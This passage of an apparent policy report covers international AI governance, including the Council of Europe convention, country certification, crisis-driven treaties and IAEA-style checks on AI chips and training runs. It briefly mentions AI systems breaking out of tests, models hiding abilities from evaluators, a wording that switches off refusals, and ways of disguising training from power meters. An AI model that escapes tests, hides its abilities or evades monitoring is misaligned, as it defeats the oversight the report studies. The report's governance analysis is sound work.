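Britain will try next, with plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and to pursue shared principles and standards, according to EconoTimes. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so it covers nearly all the governments that host important AI developers. But it decides by consensus and its statements are not binding, so the United States or China can weaken a text before it is published and ignore it afterwards. Most small states, including Barbados, have no seat of their own.

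Britain might have more success asking for technical standards than for global governance. The United States asked the FSB for its practices on AI in finance, and Kratsios announced an American initiative on standards for AI agents in the same speech in which he rejected global governance. A British presidency could build on both, for instance by proposing a common form for incident reports, or advance warning to banks when a new model can break into their systems. The American government could accept such rules without giving up its stated position, especially if companies helped to write them.

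In the Chatham House interview *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, calls for regulation soon but thinks Europe will have to follow the United States. The most capable models are American, so European governments would give up a lot by shutting them out.

Europe does have some leverage, however. The EU already regulates foreign models sold on its market, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe could in principle make access to those machines depend on common AI rules. But the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after pressure from Washington, which is some evidence for Mallaby's view.

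## Binding treaties: what has been signed, what has been designed and when states might agree

The only binding treaty devoted to AI in general is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. It had not entered into force by late October 2026. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Canada, Japan and other countries from outside Europe helped to negotiate the treaty. Researchers have designed stricter treaties, including one that would restrict trade with countries that do not meet its requirements, but these remain proposals.

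### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius requires each party to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. Each party must also have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. When an AI system seriously affects people's rights, those people must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision.

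The article on risk management comes closest to a safety rule for frontier models. A party must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to rights, and consider whether any uses call for a ban. It must also require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate", but each government decides when that is. Francesca Fanucci, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the duties "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them, SecurityWeek reports.

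Governments have even more freedom in how they treat private companies, which build most frontier models. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, it can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Norway has promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act.

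The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. This second exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on the model, so if a spy agency and a hospital use the same model, the government has to apply the convention only to the hospital's use. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, according to EU Monitor.

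Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. But parties must exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI's effects on rights, including risks found during research. This is a weak form of incident reporting, with no deadline and no definition of an incident.

### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The other signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

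The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and another three months must then pass. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it is not a member state. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The United States signed on the first day, under Joe Biden, and ratification would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only once the convention is in force, and only if the Council of Europe invites it with the agreement of every existing party. Amendments also need every party's acceptance, which makes them much harder to pass than amendments to the International Health Regulations. Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

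### How much of the three domains it covers

The convention is structured as a common minimum, because parties may protect people more than it requires and may make almost no reservations. But its drafters were concerned with dangers other than engineered pathogens and attacks on banks.

| Domain | What the convention probably covers | What it leaves out or leaves doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Unfair or unexplained AI decisions about patients | A model's help with biological weapons, especially before release |
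| Nuclear security | AI that screens or monitors workers at civil plants | AI in nuclear command |
| Finance | Discriminatory decisions about loans | Attacks on shared software, and the failure of a common supplier |

A government could argue that the right to life obliges it to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. The convention would support that argument, but it sets no capability threshold and does not require independent evaluation, so another party could study the same model and do nothing. On finance, the explanatory report says that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The report's examples include decisions about a person's creditworthiness, but a bank's customer can already seek protection from unfair decisions under national law. The convention therefore deals mostly with harms that a country can handle at home,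 and its signatories would still need another agreement for most dangers that cross borders.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A much tougher design comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

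1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each state writes them into its own law.
2. Each state's regulator licenses AI developers, large training runs and large data centres, and checks that they follow the rules.
3. The IAIO audits each country to see whether it has the required laws and can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
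5. In the strictest version, a country must apply these trade restrictions to others in order to keep its own certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of treaties. A country that punishes a cheat usually loses customers or suppliers for its own companies, so each government would rather the others did it. Under the strict version, a government that kept trading with the cheat would lose its own certificate. Punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it.

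Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries largely to protect companies' secrets. International inspectors inside a leading AI company might learn how to build its models and pass that knowledge on. A national regulator can keep those secrets within the country and show the IAIO only that its supervision works. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would cost less than creating its own agency. This would address part of the complaint that Barbados and other small states made in 2026.

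The idea comes from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States can ban the airlines of a country that fails to meet the agency's standards. The audits also lead to technical help. After a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff to correct the faults it found.

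Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft surely explain much of this improvement. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues provides more direct support. It found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims, but that those linked to trade or finance do much better.

### A country that loses its certificate

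Suppose a certified country sells $10 billion of AI services abroad each year: $4 billion to the largest IAIO member, $3 billion to other members and $3 billion to countries outside the scheme. A fifth of that revenue is profit. Meeting the IAIO's standards costs the country $1 billion a year, including the business its developers lose while waiting for tests.

A new government wants faster growth and cuts the AI regulator's budget until the tests stop. IAIO auditors discover this and give the government a year to correct it. When it does nothing, they withdraw the certificate, and the other members close their markets. The country loses $7 billion in sales, and the $1.4 billion in lost profit is more than the $1 billion it saved. It also has trouble buying new chips. The government has good reason to restore the regulator's budget.

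If the largest member has already left the IAIO and buys from whomever it likes, losing the certificate would cost the country only the $3 billion in sales to the remaining members, or $0.6 billion in profit. It would do better to save the $1 billion and go without the certificate. Its departure would shrink the certified market further, so the next country would have even less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off this kind of cascade. The United States is the most obvious such market. American companies also design most of the advanced chips, so an American exit would weaken the threat to withhold them.

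The incentive could fail even if every large market stayed in. A country that sells no AI abroad has no exports to lose, and it might welcome a developer that wanted to escape stricter rules elsewhere. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they cannot stop a download or tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Members that banned every product AI had helped to make would soon have to ban nearly everything, but much of the incentive would disappear if they banned only direct sales of AI services.

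Members might back down if their own hospitals and companies relied on a banned model, as they might under the market rule that Macron proposed. Careful companies in the uncertified country would lose their customers just as careless companies would. The scheme also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so it would do nothing about AI in nuclear command.

Certification is therefore most promising for medium-sized AI exporters that depend on foreign customers and foreign chips. It would put much less pressure on the United States and China, whose models matter most. Trager and colleagues accept that a smaller group of states might have to start the scheme. The signatories of the September call could be that group, but without the United States or China their threat to withhold chips would be weak.

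### A framework convention with protocols

States can also agree on general aims first and on detailed duties later. A framework convention sets out shared goals and a procedure for further talks. The detailed duties follow in protocols, which are separate treaties that states may join or refuse. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained hardly any specific duties. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, followed two and a half years later.

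The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has published such a plan, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). The convention would cover how to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks and make decisions as humanity about advanced AI. Its first protocol, on public safety, could sort AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules. Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

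| | Council of Europe convention | International AI Organization | CIGI framework and safety protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | Set minimum standards for civilian AI | Share benefits, reduce global risks and decide legitimately |
| Who checks | National bodies, with reports to the other parties | National regulators, which the IAIO audits | An international agency |
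| Pressure to comply | Discussion among the parties | Loss of trade | Depends on the protocol, with a body to settle disputes |
| Strongest restriction | Each party considers bans on certain uses | Licences for developers, training runs and data centres | A ban on AI that poses an extreme risk |
| Status | Signed but not in force in late October 2026 | Proposal | Proposal |

The licensing level of the CIGI plan resembles the IAIO's standards, so states could combine the two designs and use certification to enforce a protocol. The plan's two highest levels go far beyond a common minimum. If a leading company's next model counted as very high-risk, the company would have to move the work to an international laboratory. An American government that rejects global governance of AI is very unlikely to accept that, and China is unlikely to welcome it either.

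A framework convention also makes it easy for governments to stop after the first step. The World Health Assembly adopted a framework convention on tobacco in 2003, but its first protocol, on smuggling, followed only in 2012 and entered into force in 2018. Talks on ozone went faster partly because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and were finding substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as the IAIO's members would restrict trade in AI. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no harmless substitute for it.

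The Council of Europe convention allows for further instruments on specific issues, so its parties could in theory add a protocol on frontier models without negotiating a new framework. But they would start without China, and the Council's statute excludes national defence from its work.

### One treaty or several bodies

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas (2024), examines a framework convention as an alternative to separate agreements on individual problems. Others think separate arrangements are both more likely and better. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that the world would probably get a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of a single AI organisation. Cameron Kerry and colleagues at Brookings prefer a network of existing forums to a central body, and Ryan Nabil makes a related argument in the *Yale Journal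 of International Affairs*.

Working through separate existing bodies has practical advantages. WHO, the IAEA and the FSB already have staff, members and experience, so they could begin work on AI without waiting for a new treaty, and a dispute in one need not stop work in the others. The United States has left WHO but still works through the FSB, so it might cooperate on a separate financial arrangement but not on a single treaty covering health, nuclear security and finance.

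But a general-purpose model does not fall within the remit of any one of these bodies. A new model might help a trained biologist alter a virus, and might also find weaknesses in a nuclear plant's computers and break into payment software. WHO could help governments watch for an outbreak, the IAEA could advise plant operators to protect their computers, and the FSB could urge banks to repair their software. None of them could require the developer to submit the model for testing, improve its safeguards or delay its release.

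If someone found a wording that switched off the model's refusals, the model would become more dangerous in all three fields, and one repair by the developer would fix it. But if a bank discovered the wording and told only its supervisor, health and nuclear authorities may not hear of it for weeks. If three bodies tested the model separately, they would also need three sets of access, which would triple the opportunities for a leak.

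States could fill this gap with an arrangement narrower than a treaty on all of AI. One group of evaluators could test each frontier model for dangers in all three fields, then send the results on viruses to health authorities, those on nuclear plant computers to nuclear authorities and those on payment systems to financial authorities. Incident reports could follow the same routes. The existing network of government AI institutes is the obvious candidate to run the tests, although China does not belong to it and the network has no power to demand access to models. The established bodies would still do most of the work of protecting hospitals, nuclear plants and banks.

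### Agreement after a crisis

None of these designs explains why the United States and China would sign. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that they probably will not under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Better summits would not change either position, but a serious AI crisis might, because doing nothing could then be worse than cooperating.

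Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They advise governments to draft agreements now, settling their scope, main duties and means of enforcement, so that diplomats have a text ready when leaders suddenly want one. According to Chatham House, such a text should be modular, so that governments could adopt the parts that fit the crisis, and should rely on existing means of enforcement where possible. The UN's Global Dialogue could host informal talks on the text.

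Crises often fail to produce common rules. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed. According to Chatham House, this was because no international body had authority over the problem or a plan for it. COVID-19 did far more damage, yet governments blamed one another and argued about where the virus came from. The 2008 financial crisis led to many more such rules, partly because it hit all the major economies at once and central banks already knew how to work together.

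This evidence suggests that an AI disaster in finance would be the most likely to produce common rules, because both powers already belong to the FSB and a frozen payment system would hurt both. Common rules would be less likely after an epidemic that someone had started with help from AI, because investigators could easily fail to prove where the germ came from, as with COVID-19, or what part AI had played. If a disaster hurt only one of the two powers, it might blame the other instead of negotiating with it.

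### Chernobyl and the Kigali Amendment

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires a state to give prompt warning of an accident whose radiation could harm other countries, and the other arranges emergency help. The warning convention entered into force a month later. Chatham House cites these agreements as cooperation that the Cold War had previously blocked.

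The history also supports the advice to draft early. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting radiation releases, and the negotiators built on them. The disaster quickly led states to accept a duty to warn, but the two conventions did not make reactors safer. States adopted a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, eight years after the disaster. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. For AI, this suggests that governments could agree on incident reporting within months of a disaster but might need much longer to agree on testing and licences.

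Chatham House's other main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that strongly warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon put forward their own, so diplomats had a complete draft years before they had the votes to adopt it. When enough governments were ready, they could negotiate dates and amounts instead of drafting a treaty from scratch.

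The Kigali Amendment supports the case for drafting early, but it is poor evidence that agreement needs a crisis, because no sudden disaster preceded it. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs. Companies were developing replacements, poorer countries got later deadlines, and an existing fund helped them pay. The United States and China have both since joined the amendment. Patient bargaining can evidently bring both powers into a binding environmental agreement, at least when the gases it covers give neither a military advantage.

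Governments may also agree when a race becomes too expensive. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain could no longer afford to compete in building warships, and the United States had little need for more of them, so a limit suited both. The treaty curbed battleship building, but competition moved to cruisers, which it barely limited. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. An AI treaty that limited one kind of model could likewise push developers towards another.

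### Harms that leave no second chance

Waiting for a crisis before agreeing on a treaty works only if the crisis is bad enough to change minds but mild enough to recover from. The world may not be able to recover from some AI harms. If a dangerous open-weight model spreads, states cannot recall the copies by signing a treaty later. A highly contagious engineered germ could kill millions before diplomats met. Some researchers also fear that people could permanently lose control of a very capable AI system, which might leave nobody to negotiate a treaty.

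If governments wait for a disaster to prompt an agreement, it is partly a matter of luck whether irreversible damage comes first. Suppose that, out of every 100 AI accidents and attacks, 70 are too small to affect policy, 25 shock governments into an agreement and 5 do irreversible damage. If they happen in random order, there is a one in six chance that irreversible damage comes before any useful shock, because 5 of the 30 larger events are irreversible. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be far lower or higher. But even a much smaller chance would be a strong reason not to rely on a disaster to bring about an agreement.

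Wilkinson and colleagues would reply that they advise governments to prepare rather than wait, and that preparation helps in either case. That is fair, but their pessimism could still give reluctant governments an excuse to delay. Cooper's essay, which Chatham House itself published four months later, argued that states must not wait for an AI Hiroshima.

A near miss can sometimes lead states to agree, as a disaster can. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended without a nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and under water. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect so far. Systems that broke out of their tests helped to prompt the September call, but they did not lead to a treaty between the United States and China. Fuller reports might make such incidents more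 persuasive, which is a reason to begin incident reporting before states agree on anything else.

A ready-made text would need regular revision. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that licences might apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The EU's AI Act already uses a figure ten times higher to identify the models that may pose the greatest risks. Better methods also keep changing what developers can do with a given amount of computing. A draft should therefore leave such figures to an annex that experts can revise every few months.

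## Nuclear inspection as a model: could compliance with AI rules be checked?

People who want binding rules on AI often point to the IAEA's safeguards as a model. These are inspections that check whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons. They work because bomb material is scarce, measurable and hard to make in secret. AI chips share some of these properties, but finished AI models have almost none of them.

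### How IAEA safeguards work

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and report any changes. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and count, weigh or sample the material. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved it between visits.

The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 101 kg, 9 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency tries to detect such a loss within about a month, because a state could turn separated plutonium into a weapon within weeks.

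Measurements are never exact. At a large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason inspectors also need the seals and cameras.

If a state cannot explain a discrepancy, the case goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. In North Korea's case, inspectors caught a false declaration, but nobody made the government stop. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, while the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. It refused a further inspection, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

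South Africa was a clearer success. It built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The government then opened its sites and old production records to inspectors, who found no evidence that it had kept any material back.

The worst failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme during the 1980s, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They checked the material Iraq had declared and did not search the other buildings. The full programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA has since offered states an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can refuse it.

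The success of inspections can also be temporary. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) counted Iran among the countries where the IAEA had helped to prevent proliferation "thus far". In June 2026, after a war, the agency's head said Iran needed a "very strong" verification system (Hürriyet Daily News, *'Very strong' nuclear verification needed in Iran after war*).

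### Calls for an AI version, and the objection to them

In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for states to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), A-Baki also told AFP that the United States and China must reach an understanding on AI, but did not propose inspections.

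In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency and trial inspections of data centres. The inspections would cover only the largest clusters of chips and be designed to protect trade secrets. *AI needs trust*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that AI arms control will fail if nobody can check whether commitments are kept.

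Afina and Lewis argue in a Chatham House article that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is general-purpose software that would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain". They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and preferred a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, which the UN has since created for AI. The Russian scholar Vadim Kozyulin considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

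*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that the analogy also conflates two kinds of checking. The IAEA checks that countries are not using their civil nuclear programmes to make weapons, while arms control treaties let rival powers check one another's weapons. The United States and China have the most advanced AI, which puts them in the position of the nuclear-armed states, and those states have never let the IAEA supervise their arsenals. An agreement between the two would therefore be more like a Cold War missile treaty than IAEA safeguards.

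### Scarce material and copyable software

Making more plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant, but an AI model is a file that can be copied. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download that in about 22 hours. The IAEA's one-month timescale would therefore be far too slow. If a government promised to delete a dangerous model, nobody could prove that it had destroyed every copy.

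Chips are a better equivalent of plutonium. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, although a handful can run the finished model. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. But inspectors cannot infer a chip's purpose from its presence, as they can with highly enriched uranium. The same chip can help design a medicine and later train a prohibited model, so inspectors would have to know what it was used for as well as where it was.

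### Few sites and many sites

The IAEA applies safeguards at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The number of large data centres is probably similar. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement. The estimate is probably too low, and many of these sites do no AI work.

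The comparison fails for smaller sites. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power to run 100 such chips. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use as much electricity.

### State programmes and private companies

Private companies own most frontier AI projects and would fear that inspections could expose their secrets, so Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants and holds the state responsible for them, so private ownership is not itself an obstacle to inspection.

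Compliance would be harder to check for military AI. Barnett warns that governments may not allow inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes. A country could then comply at every commercial site while training a prohibited model on an army base. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that accept full inspections have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has made a similar promise about military AI.

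### What inspectors could count

Inspectors could start with chips. An international register could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. A chip could also help to prove where it is by answering coded signals from servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

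A register would not cover all the chips companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, would remain unaccounted for.

Large data centres can be recognised in satellite images by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program identified every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

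Training runs are the next thing to check. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which Ansari summarises. It works roughly as follows:

1. Software built into each chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model in training and records a digital fingerprint of it.
2. Inspectors collect these records from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer supplies a full account of the training run.
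4. Inspectors repeat parts of the run on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match the fingerprints.

Random sampling lets inspectors detect violations by checking only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a prohibited run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. But sampling cannot detect a run on chips that the inspectors do not know about, just as inspections of declared nuclear sites in Iraq missed the undeclared ones.

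Inspectors could check test results by repeating the tests. They would also need a fingerprint of the model, so that a developer could not submit a harmless version and sell a different one. These checks need little new technology, but they need independent testers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by outside firms that the companies choose.

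### Working methods and designs

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet developed a secure and efficient way to prove what had happened in a training run. In April 2026 Ansari still listed such proofs as needing research. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they were to use, and classed on-site inspection, export controls and the collection of cloud companies' billing records as ready. Those rated not ready included tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's calculations and built-in switches that would disable an unlicensed chip.

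Developing the meters could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four years. If chip companies began in January 2027, inspectors could start relying on the meters between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for checking compliance that could back one another up. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record data traffic or power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These three could begin with fairly little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

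Researchers have made some progress since, particularly in measuring electricity. Training uses power in a regular rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when a developer hides training among declared inference (running finished models for users). The only trick that weakened the detector was varying the amount of real work in each step, and repeated checks still caught most disguised runs within a day. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used electrical measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip for a similar purpose. But a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and a government that wanted to cheat could spend years looking for ways to fool the sensors.

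Devices to monitor data traffic are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare the traffic with the declared work. The device would not help them find an undeclared cluster.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-site inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology. For example, if nobody can prove remotely that a cluster is idle, a foreign inspector can visit and see that it is unplugged. This requires political willingness rather than better sensors, and China's reluctance to give outsiders access suggests that the willingness may be harder to get.

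### A fixed compute limit after three years

The main technical doubt about these methods is that a fixed limit on compute restricts AI ability less as training becomes more efficient. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and stresses that the evidence is poor.

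The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A run of that size takes 10,000 H100 chips 29 days at about 40 per cent of their top speed. The table shows what the same ability would require three years later if the yearly rate stayed constant.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | Calculations needed after three years | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
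| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,250 for 29 days |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 for 29 days |
| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 for about 2 days |

Today's run needs about 10 MW, which is roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. By Ho's best guess, reaching the same ability three years later would take ten chips, which would use about as much power as a few electric ovens. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the site would by then be too small for satellites to find reliably.

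Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a yearly fall of two- to sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development, finds a 16- to 60-fold fall for recent models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold by one method, which it describes as quite unreliable.

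In September 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure measures money rather than training compute, so it cannot replace the rates in the table.

Small developers may benefit less than the table implies. Ten chips may not have enough memory to train a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Ho also thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, some of which larger models generate. If so, a developer with ten chips might still need data from a company with 100,000.

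States could lower the limit every year. Ho's best guess is that they would have to cut it from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> calculations in three years to keep AI systems of the same ability under control. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies, whose sites would be very hard to find. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that holding back AI for more than a few months would require states to restrict some AI research as well. Such restrictions would go far beyond a common set of minimum rules.

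A rule requiring developers to test frontier models would have less of this problem. The most capable model of 2029 will probably still come from one of that year's largest training runs, in a building that inspectors can find. States would only need to raise the threshold as those runs grew. Monitoring compute can therefore help states learn about new dangers early, but it can delay the spread of a new ability only briefly.

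### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models shorten the time further, because users can download a model instead of training one. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, as the evidence on hacking suggests, a dangerous ability could spread years before small developers could afford to reproduce it.

Inspection could still help before a model is published. The best open-weight models also come from large training runs, mostly in China. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could find those runs and evaluators could test the models before their developers released them. Without China, inspections of American data centres would only give defenders more time, as American controls on releases do now.

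Once a model is published, inspectors would have to monitor every computer that could run it. Barnett considers this so difficult that states would do better to prevent such models from being trained. But inspection before release cannot rule out that a seemingly safe model will become dangerous later, when users retrain it or connect it to better tools.

### Which parts of a common floor could be checked

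The 2026 proposals do not limit compute, so most of their elements would be easier to check than the rules Shavit had in mind. The table lists these elements roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Element | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Help with capacity | Money paid, staff trained and access given | Whether the new staff can work independently |
| A body that can convene states | Whether it meets and who attends | Evidence that a government keeps back |
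| Independent evaluation | Whether evaluators received the access they were promised | A model that nobody submitted |
| Testing before release | Published results, which others can repeat | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Capability thresholds | Outside tests of the ability in question | Abilities that a model hides or that testers fail to bring out |
| Incident reporting | Complaints from victims, staff reports and computer logs | Failures that nobody outside noticed |

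Incident reporting is the hardest requirement to check because a country that hides incidents looks the same as one that has none, though it may also be the requirement that least needs checking. Developers have more reason to avoid independent evaluation, but an evaluator knows immediately if a developer refuses access.

A ban on secret training runs above a certain size would rank below every element in the table, because inspectors would have to show that no hidden data centre existed anywhere in a country, including on its military bases.

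### The case for partial checking

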